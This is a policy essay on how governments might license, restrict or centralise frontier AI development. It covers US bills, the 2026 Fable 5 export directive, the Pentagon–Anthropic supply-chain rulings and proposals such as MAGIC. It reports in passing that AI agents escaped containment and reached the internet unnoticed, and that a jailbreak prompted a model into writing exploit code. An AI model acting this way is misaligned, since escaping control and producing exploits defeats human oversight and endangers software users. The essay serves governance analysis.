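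Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of requiring approval later. They recommend learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests, which could overcome some of the difficulties. A legislature that took this advice might require testing now and add a licence for each danger once the tests for it were reliable. The main objection is that a catastrophe may happen before then, and if the harm could be irreversible, allowing models whose safety is uncertain is also risky.

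### Three American proposals, from licence to compulsory testing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that he favoured creating an agency that would license AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke licences. OpenAI's 2026 plan would give CAISI no such power.

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley, its senior Republican, published a one-page framework that September. It called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The framework set no compute threshold. A licensed company would have to manage risks, test models before release, govern its data and report harmful incidents, and the body could audit applicants. Most of these conditions concern how a company works, so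 the plan was closest to a developer licence.

The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024) was milder. Mitt Romney introduced the bill with another Republican, two Democrats and an independent. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or built for fields such as biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A new office in the Commerce Department would design an evaluation, and developers would have to run it and submit the results before releasing a model. The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and forbid the release if the developer had not done enough to address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

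The developer may release the model if the office does nothing, so this is a power to block release rather than a licensing requirement. The text doesn't require developers to wait during a review, though the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation. No one would need permission to train a model, but developers would have to follow official standards for adversarial testing and for protecting model weights. The office could not require tests for loss of control.

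The bill did include some of the machinery that a training licence would need. Owners would have to report any data centre able to perform 10²⁰ operations a second. At full theoretical speed, such a centre would reach the bill's threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or about 12 days. At 40% of that speed, it would take 29 days. Officials would therefore have known where in the country someone could train a covered model within a month. Sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing would also have had to check the identity of foreign customers. Romney introduced the bill two weeks before that Congress ended, and it lapsed.

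In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the Department of Energy to set up a testing programme within 90 days. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over their code, training data and weights. Holding the weights of several leading developers would make the department an attractive target for spies.

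Developers would have to take part in the testing programme before releasing a covered model, and the programme would give each one a formal report on its model's risks. Unlike the licence the same senators had proposed two years earlier, the bill would let a company release a model even after a very bad report.

The bill mentions nationalisation once, in the list of the programme's tasks. Officials would have to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill does not authorise a takeover. Within 360 days, the Energy Secretary would also have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing, and then update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

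The table sets these three proposals beside the much stricter bill that followed in 2026.

| Proposal | Compute threshold | May a company train without permission? | May it release without permission? | Heaviest penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework, 2023 | None given | Unclear | No | None given |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, after testing and notice, unless the office forbids it | 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a forbidden model; fines of up to $1 million a day |
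| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Above 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes, if it takes part in testing | Fines of at least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 2026 | 10²⁵ for the pause; none for superintelligence | No | No | 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate |

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, introduced a bill on September 23, 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with certain warning signs of it, and pause work on other advanced models until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules for them.

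The pause would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, according to the sponsors' section-by-section summary, which Stan (2026) cites in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the threshold at "more than" 10²⁵. The two versions differ only for a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ operations, and nobody measures training compute that precisely. The threshold is a tenth of the one in the two earlier Senate bills and the same as the EU's.

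Stan reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. It would have no fixed end date, so a president who disliked AI could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted faster progress could end it sooner by filling them quickly and approving lenient rules.

A long pause would also become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling sixfold a year, after two years a model trained with just under 10²⁵ FLOP could match one that would have needed 36 times as much, or 3.6 × 10²⁶, when the pause began. Progress would probably slow, because developers find better methods partly by running large experiments, but small models would still improve. The bill's bans on capabilities therefore matter, because they apply however little compute a model used.

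After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that each qualifying model would need approval before deployment. The bill combines a developer licence with a release licence. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. It would also monitor frontier systems at every stage of development and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

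The penalties are far heavier than those in other American AI bills. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what they call the "corporate death penalty", which Tom's Guide describes as losing authorisation to operate and possibly forfeiting the intellectual property and assets involved in a violation.

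### Would the ban cover models that already exist?

The sponsors described superintelligence differently in two documents. Their September 3 summary, issued before the bill was final, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Their September 23 release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. A model that matches human performance without exceeding it would meet only the earlier definition.

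The best current models probably meet the earlier definition, because their abilities cover a broad range in the ordinary sense of the term. They outscore human experts on practical virology problems, and they match or beat a typical adult at programming, translation, summarising documents and answering questions about most academic subjects.

Under the later wording, whether building a model is a crime depends on which people and tasks the regulator chooses for comparison. Suppose it picks 100 cognitive tasks, and a model does better than a typical adult on 85 of them, a typical professional on 60 and the best specialists on 15. Building the model is a crime if the regulator compares it with typical adults or professionals, because it exceeds their performance on most tasks, but legal if the comparison is with the best specialists. A different list of tasks, such as one with more image work,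 could reverse either result. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes that computers have beaten people at specialised tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide how wide a range of tasks is too wide.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of 2025 also uses the phrase "match or exceed", but its definition of superintelligence is less likely to cover ordinary models because a system must also work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. Officials would use the definition to study a possible danger, and no prison sentence would depend on it.

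A system also meets the Sanders–Casar definition if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nobody can test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from lesser skills, such as breaking into networks, designing viruses and evading shutdown. The September 3 summary also counted "undermining" the US government as an example of disempowerment, a term that could describe a disinformation campaign. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government.

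The bill covers today's models more clearly through its ban on what it calls precursor characteristics. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining these as characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers.

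Reason notes that the sponsors say in their own press release that existing models have both abilities. The evidence supports the sponsors' claim. GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network without help, and METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the use of AI in its research. A lawyer might dispute whether that acceleration, roughly a doubling, counts as "greatly", but a model that does the research itself would break the rule regardless of how much it sped up the work.

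The critics are therefore right about the wording, although the sponsors may not consider it a mistake. Casar said in the September 23 release that the bill would "immediately halt" capabilities such as developing biochemical weapons and building new AI in place of human researchers. Tom's Guide is also right that the bill would not automatically prohibit every chatbot, since a weak one might show none of the listed traits.

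The department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might be able to keep a modified version of its model. Some traits would be easier to remove than others. A developer might train a model not to resist being switched off, but could hardly remove its ability to attack software while leaving its ability to repair software, because both require finding flaws in the code.

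Banning possession is also difficult because thousands of people may have downloaded an open-weight model before anyone learned that it had a forbidden trait. The bill's penalties cover people outside AI companies who violate it recklessly, so a hobbyist who knew about the trait and kept the file could face them.

Reason objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Covering recklessness makes sense, because if only deliberate violations were crimes, a developer would be safest not testing for forbidden capabilities at all. Recklessness normally means ignoring a known risk, so a company that suspected a dangerous capability and refused to look for it could still be guilty. The objection is stronger when the forbidden capability is vaguely defined, because people then face prison for misjudging what "greatly accelerate" means. A numerical limit would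 help, as would a formal ruling from the department before any prosecution.

### Whether to forbid it now

The sponsors' main argument is that companies have already lost control of some systems and will not stop voluntarily. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites admissions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their AI had escaped control and hacked other companies. In one case, according to the office, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and the company took nearly two weeks to notice.

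The same release cites statements by Meta and OpenAI in 2025 that they would halt development if their technology outgrew their ability to operate it safely, and a similar commitment by Anthropic in 2023. Sanders and Casar say their bill would hold companies to their word, but it would go well beyond what the companies promised, which was to stop under certain conditions that they would judge themselves. The bill would stop them without waiting for those conditions. Its ban on superintelligence would continue even if somebody found a way to make superintelligence safe, until Congress passed another law to allow it.

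Some employees of AI companies support a ban on superintelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who considers superintelligence a gamble that could end very well or very badly and thinks nobody should take it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, called existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Their support is weak evidence of how widely their colleagues agree.

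Townhall's *Bernie Sanders Is Set to Declare AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) makes the conservative case against a ban. It argues that the supposed cases of rogue AI result largely from human choices, that nobody can know what AI will become, and that a ban would give up large expected benefits for medicine, education and the economy based on a guess.

The point about human choices is a weak argument against a licence. Someone at OpenAI chose how to contain those agents and how closely to watch them, and a licence could set conditions for such choices. The point is a stronger argument against a permanent ban, since better choices might be enough to make the technology safe.

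The argument from uncertainty depends on who should bear the burden of proof. Townhall would let companies continue until someone shows that the harm will outweigh the benefit. Sanders would make them stop until someone shows that they can continue safely, much as the FDA requires a drug company to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. But he offers no trial that a company could pass for superintelligence, so the FDA comparison isn't enough to justify that part of his bill. The best available justification is that a mistake might be impossible to reverse.

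A ban in one country also leaves developers elsewhere free to continue. The bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and use export controls against superintelligence abroad. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI drafted. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that private members' bills like his very rarely become law.

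### After the November elections

The American bill has two versions, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and neither has left committee. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers.

The bill would still be very hard to pass. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a determined minority, and so far this one's support has come mainly from progressive Democrats. President Trump could then veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, he told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence".

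In November Casar suggested starting with a narrower "skinny bill" to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly design better AI systems. He thought some Republicans might support it. When asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, but Reason found that that bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it.

A short bill would have to set a numerical limit, and the number would decide whom it affected. METR's range for Anthropic's acceleration extends well below and well above twofold, so if the bill banned anything more than a doubling, regulators could not tell whether the company was breaking the law. A fivefold limit would clearly allow Anthropic's current research, but by the time a company exceeded it, its models might be improving faster than officials could test them.

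## Government orders to private laboratories under existing law

A government can direct a frontier laboratory without a licensing law by using its existing powers over exports, defence production and its own purchases. In 2026 the Trump administration used or threatened to use all three against Anthropic. Politicians also proposed a fourth route, making the state a shareholder.

| Instrument | What the government does | Example from 2026 | What the company may still do |
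|---|---|---|---|
| Order about access | Forbids a company to let certain people use a model without a licence | The Commerce Department's June directive | Train new models and serve everyone else |
| Order about production | Makes a company accept a contract, or decides who gets scarce supplies | The Pentagon's threat to use the Defense Production Act | Use whatever staff and chips remain for its own work |
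| Procurement sanction | Stops buying from a company and bars contractors from using its products in government work | The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designation | Sell to other customers |
| Ownership stake | Acquires shares, perhaps with votes or board seats | Senator Sanders's proposal for half of each large AI company | Whatever its board and shareholders allow |

None of these instruments makes research illegal. They threaten a company's customers, computers or independence, and the company may change its models in response.

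### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders. Amazon researchers then found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software flaws and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that reviewers at the National Security Agency also raised concerns.

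The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's version from former White House AI adviser David Sacks, who said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model and that the company refused. Anthropic said the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

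On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, even a foreign employee in its American offices, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A Bloomberg report carried by NewsTimes (2026) states that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

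Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. He allowed organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had changed its safeguards to include a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company promised officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for their research. Some of this continued earlier cooperation, but the June 2 executive order had left such access voluntary. The Commerce Department had thus influenced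 how a private laboratory designed and tested its models without any AI-specific law.

OpenAI also restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 that month. Two White House offices had asked the company to limit the release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI said it was giving a small group of partners a preview at the government's request and planned wider access within weeks. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) overstate the legal position in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* when they write that the administration extended its restrictions to this model.

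Still, OpenAI would have found it hard to refuse two weeks after the directive to Anthropic. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the voluntary scheme (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

Export controls usually restrict what a company sends abroad. They also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Rozenshtein thinks this rule applies most clearly to model weights, but Anthropic's customers never receive the weights.

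Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the Commerce Department's approach novel. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests lawmakers thought it lacked this power.

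The government could reply that rivals can copy a model's skills through distillation, which means training another model on a huge number of its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* counters that the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country excludes a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the human-readable source code from it. If that possibility does not make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make chatting with a model one.

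The letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The order nevertheless covered every foreign national in the world. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn it. The department withdrew the order a week later, so the company no longer needed the injunction it had requested. Withdrawing an order during a lawsuit can leave its legality undecided, and officials may try the same approach again.

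### The response abroad

On June 13 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it marketed as offering access without borders. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model the next day. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra as providing frontier capability without the risk of export controls.

Graylin and Rosenwasser treat all three announcements as responses to the directive. Competitive models take a long time to train, so the directive could have affected the timing and advertising of the announcements, but hardly the models themselves. They also report that Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service offering many models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026, though most of that period came before June. The directive gave foreign customers another reason to switch, but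 there is little evidence yet of how many switched because of it.

Allied governments had a more direct grievance, since some already relied on Mythos to find flaws in critical systems. Just Security contrasts the directive with a presidential memorandum issued a week earlier, which told American security agencies to make sure no company could cut off an AI system their missions depended on. Washington had now cut off its allies in this way. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, warned that a country dependent on others for technology can be "unplugged overnight".

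Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) argues that supporting Washington's strategy does not protect an AI company from government orders. Anthropic received the directive two days after Amodei endorsed tighter controls on chip exports and American leadership of a coalition of democracies.

### What the Defense Production Act might allow

The government can also compel a company to supply goods or services. On February 24, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might use the Defense Production Act to do so. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses", but Anthropic would not permit its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

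According to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, the government can compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence. It can also control the distribution of materials, services and facilities essential to it, which could include computer chips and data centres.

A data centre that could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in 29 days would need about 116 days if a government contract took three quarters of its chips. If officials reserved nearly all advanced chips for a public project, private companies could not train frontier models, even if no law prohibited it. Hastings-Woodhouse calls this a possible "de-facto ban" that would not require nationalising the companies.

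She thinks the Act, read literally, appears to allow such measures, but notes that their feasibility is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Taking most of an industry's computers would surely be a major decision of the kind that judges may now say requires explicit permission.

It is also unclear how far an order could require a company to change the model itself. Anthropic's limits on military use were terms in a contract, and the company had no technical means of enforcing them, so the Pentagon could argue that it only wanted an existing product on different terms. If the Pentagon wanted the model retrained to do things the model currently refuses to do, it would be ordering a new product from researchers who objected to making it, which would require a broader reading of the Act.

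### The supply-chain case

Hegseth did not carry out the threat. On February 27, after Anthropic refused his terms, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do any business with Anthropic, including non-military work. On March 3 he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with government systems.

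Because the Pentagon relied on two statutes, the challenges went to two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first statute's definition of a risk, which requires an adversary who might commit sabotage or subversion.

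The government's conduct weakened its case. Hegseth would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security under the Defense Production Act, yet days later he called it a threat. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, an official emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a new contract. The judge left the Pentagon free to end its own contracts lawfully and choose another supplier.

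On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute. That statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude when it trained the model not to perform certain tasks, and that its motives did not matter. The court also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

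The different definitions explain part of the conflict between the rulings, but the courts also focused on different issues. Judge Lin stressed that Anthropic could not access a copy of Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The appeals court feared that the company might design Claude to refuse tasks the Pentagon considered necessary and within its contract. Both points can be true, because a developer with no access to an installed model still decides how to train the next one.

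If the appeals ruling stands, the Pentagon will have more influence over safety training, since other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. Anthropic argued in its October 13 petition for a rehearing that the ruling presumptively applies to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the petition on November 18. Meanwhile, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not bar other agencies from using it.

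The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in tools that work when its soldiers need them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company supplying critical technology creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier and keep Claude out of military systems, but it does not justify Hegseth's first announcement, which would have punished contractors for using Claude in unrelated civilian work.

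### Public ownership stakes

Senator Sanders has proposed that the public own half of each large AI company through a sovereign wealth fund. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior Trump administration officials have held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits.

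A public stake need not give the government any control over research. Investors valued Anthropic at more than $900 billion in June. A fund could hold half of its shares, worth over $450 billion at that valuation, for the income and never vote. But even a very small stake can give a state great influence if its shares carry a veto. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that China holds "golden shares" in leading AI firms. Such shares usually give the state special rights.

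In R Street's critique, Adam Thierer argues that officials with a stake would decide which companies and technical approaches deserve support, harming competition and innovation. He prefers broad taxes or rules that apply to everyone. His objection is strongest against shares with control rights. A passive fund would leave more decisions to the market and could still give the public a share of the profits.

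Even a passive fund would create a conflict of interest for a government that also regulates safety. If officials ordered a dangerous model off the market, the public fund would bear part of the loss. Officials would therefore have a financial reason to spare a company the government partly owned and to be strict with its competitors. A board seat could give the government information about internal models before release, but a reporting law could do that without the conflict.

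### Speed without standards

The best argument for using existing powers is speed. Anthropic disabled its models within hours of receiving one letter, whereas Congress has spent months on the FRONTIER Act without passing it. If a model were helping someone attack a power grid, officials could not wait for a new statute or a public consultation. Publishing their evidence might also show other attackers how to do the same.

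Officials also had reason to act before they understood the whole problem. A harmless jailbreak may be a sign that worse ones are possible, and it can take days to find out whether they are. With such limited evidence, a short suspension is easier to defend than a permanent ban.

The directive had no published standard, however. On June 18, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House wrote to Lutnick to ask, among other things, whether the department had judged all models by the same test, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the restrictions lifted (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A developer that wanted to avoid a similar order could not have known the answers.

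The government probably did not treat companies equally. Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code as Fable 5. The company had an interest in that result, but outsiders could check it by repeating the test. If the result is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little or nothing to reduce the danger from the reported technique, because attackers could use another model. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber skills.

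Kessler told Congress that the order followed an evaluation of the model's risks and did not need the interagency review that licence applications receive. His explanation does not settle whether the law on emerging technologies required public notice, as the representatives believed. Earlier review would also have helped the government, because it had been fighting Anthropic in court since March and even a justified order could look like retaliation.

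The order's foreign-national rule also risked slowing the repair, because it barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models they might have needed to fix. The order did not cover citizens or permanent residents, who include many foreign-born engineers. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they cite a foreign-born share of up to 70% of technical staff to claim that such a rule bars most engineers from using their own laboratories' models. Lutnick exempted Anthropic's employees after two weeks, but only for Mythos 5.

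Congress could let the government act almost as quickly while adding the missing protections. The FRONTIER Act's provisional orders could last more than twice as long as the June controls, but they would require a finding of imminent risk and come with a right to a quick hearing.

These powers differ from confinement because they leave research in private hands. During the June controls, Anthropic could still train new models in its own buildings, which a confinement rule would forbid, and its American staff could lawfully use the two restricted models. Officials could still come close to confinement by using the Defense Production Act to reserve most advanced chips for a government project. Private frontier research would remain legal, but few companies would have the computers to do it.

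## Proposals to move research into government facilities

Several writers want to go further than reserving chips for a public project and make the most powerful research lawful only at a site that governments control. They often call their plans a "Manhattan Project for AI", after the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, or a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. People use both labels for very different plans. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage says his own definition of a CERN for AI leaves open questions such as the project's goal, which countries belong, and whether it starts from scratch or builds on existing companies.

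### Four questions that define confinement

Four questions separate these plans:

- Who controls the site where the research happens?
- Does the law forbid the same research everywhere else?
- Is the purpose to proceed more cautiously or to get there faster?
- Does one country take part, or several?

A plan counts as confinement only if one or more governments control the site and the law forbids the research elsewhere. The type of confinement depends on the plan's purpose and membership.

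A national crash programme can fail this test however large and secret it is. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a programme like the Manhattan Project to race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work. If Congress built a guarded laboratory with a million chips but OpenAI and Google could still lawfully train equally powerful models, the programme would only add another frontier developer.

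Public projects proposed elsewhere have the same limitation. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a European laboratory controlled by its member countries, which might include Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Leicht's *The Moonshot* sketches a project that middle powers would fund jointly because none could afford it alone. Neither coalition could outlaw research in California or Beijing, so even a ban in the member countries would confine only a small part of the world's frontier research.

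Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that if the two companies fail financially, the government should turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. Their researchers would work for the public, but this would not confine research to government facilities, because a competitor that had stayed solvent could continue its own research.

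Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* is a well-known case for a national project. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) cites it as an example of a proposal for an American-led Manhattan Project that would compete with a similar one in China. A country can run such a race without banning private research. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) cites Aschenbrenner on a possible trillion-dollar computing cluster that would use 20% of American electricity. If only a state could pay for such a cluster, the research would end up in one place without a law requiring it.

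### Plans for a guarded site

Ian Hogarth's "island" is the simplest plan. He described it in an April 2023 Financial Times essay, which Today in the Markets reproduced as *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. The island would be an air-gapped facility, with no connection to outside networks, where experts would try to build "God-like AI." Every other attempt to build such a system would be illegal, and nobody could sell one off the island until it was provably safe. Hogarth compared this to the strict rules on experiments with dangerous viruses. For narrow AI tools, he preferred something like the regulation of new medicines.

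Hogarth used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can transform the world. His ban therefore depends on what a developer is trying to build. A company that said it was only improving a coding assistant might be allowed to keep working outside the government site, even if its model were as capable as any built there. Hogarth gave no compute threshold and did not name the governments that would run the site. He cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. Hogarth, who owned shares in Anthropic, said he would support a practical plan to turn it and the other leading companies into a similar organisation.

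The following month, Samuel Hammond's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) set out a more detailed American plan, which sorted research into three tiers. "Green" work, which uses or extends existing models and includes nearly all commercial products, would continue freely. "Orange" work, such as training a model slightly more powerful than GPT-4, would require confidential disclosure, safety tests, outside audits and closed weights. "Red" work would include very large training runs, which would be allowed only in secure, government-owned data centres. Companies would do this research themselves under official supervision and would not be nationalised.

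Hammond wanted the government to build models far more powerful than companies could profitably build, including some it had reason to think dangerous, to learn what such models could do years before anyone could sell them. He estimated that training GPT-4 cost no more than $200 million and that the Manhattan Project cost $24 billion in today's money, which would pay for 120 such training runs. He accepted that one of these models might suddenly become superintelligent, but preferred to find out under controlled conditions. He did not want to slow AI down, and his project could create the most dangerous models sooner than the market would.

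Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed a much more cautious institution with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. Signatory countries would outlaw all other training runs above a compute threshold, with 10²⁴ FLOP as the suggested limit. Cloud companies would enforce the limit at first, since they already track the size of their customers' jobs. Later, member countries would also monitor AI chips and restrict exports to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

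MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs they could understand and whose abilities they could limit. They would have to match existing capabilities with a provably safe system before building anything stronger. If they could not prove a system safe, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. They would work under military-style security, with background checks, "lifestyle monitoring", teams that do not share their work, and possible prison sentences for leaks. They could not work on similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a single site in a neutral country such as Singapore, but say a network of fewer than ten laboratories might also work.

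The proposed threshold was low even in 2023. According to Belfield, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit, so OpenAI could not lawfully have trained it again. Hausenloy and colleagues say narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before. But a limit on operations would apply to narrow and general models alike, so the treaty would have to explicitly exempt very large narrow models.

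Belfield's own plan would confine research to government facilities gradually, if at all. The United States and allies such as Britain, Japan and the Netherlands would form a partnership with companies that could include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI to build the huge data centres that frontier training needs. He would leave China out, because frontier AI has military uses and the risk of theft is very high. He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies share the cost but the United States has first access to the advanced capabilities. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, and the US government would probably make the final decisions after consulting its partners.

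The partnership would start with a pilot and then build larger clusters. In its fourth phase it would absorb the remaining private and national projects. Manufacturers could then sell their best chips preferentially, and eventually exclusively, to the partnership for a set period. Private training would remain legal, but companies could not buy the newest chips for it. Belfield hopes that a clear lead over rivals would give the partnership time to be careful, but he ranks it as less feasible than either a private project or a purely national one.

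Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AGI development, but says a central project would still need someone able to stop a training run. She recommends giving a board of technical experts legal authority to approve or reject the training of new models, and letting either leaders or technical staff start an emergency pause. Staff would report on a model at regular intervals, whenever it showed a listed capability, and each time developers scaled up its effective compute (which also counts improvements in algorithms) by a set factor. In 2025, the companies' own frameworks triggered new tests at a factor of two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind.

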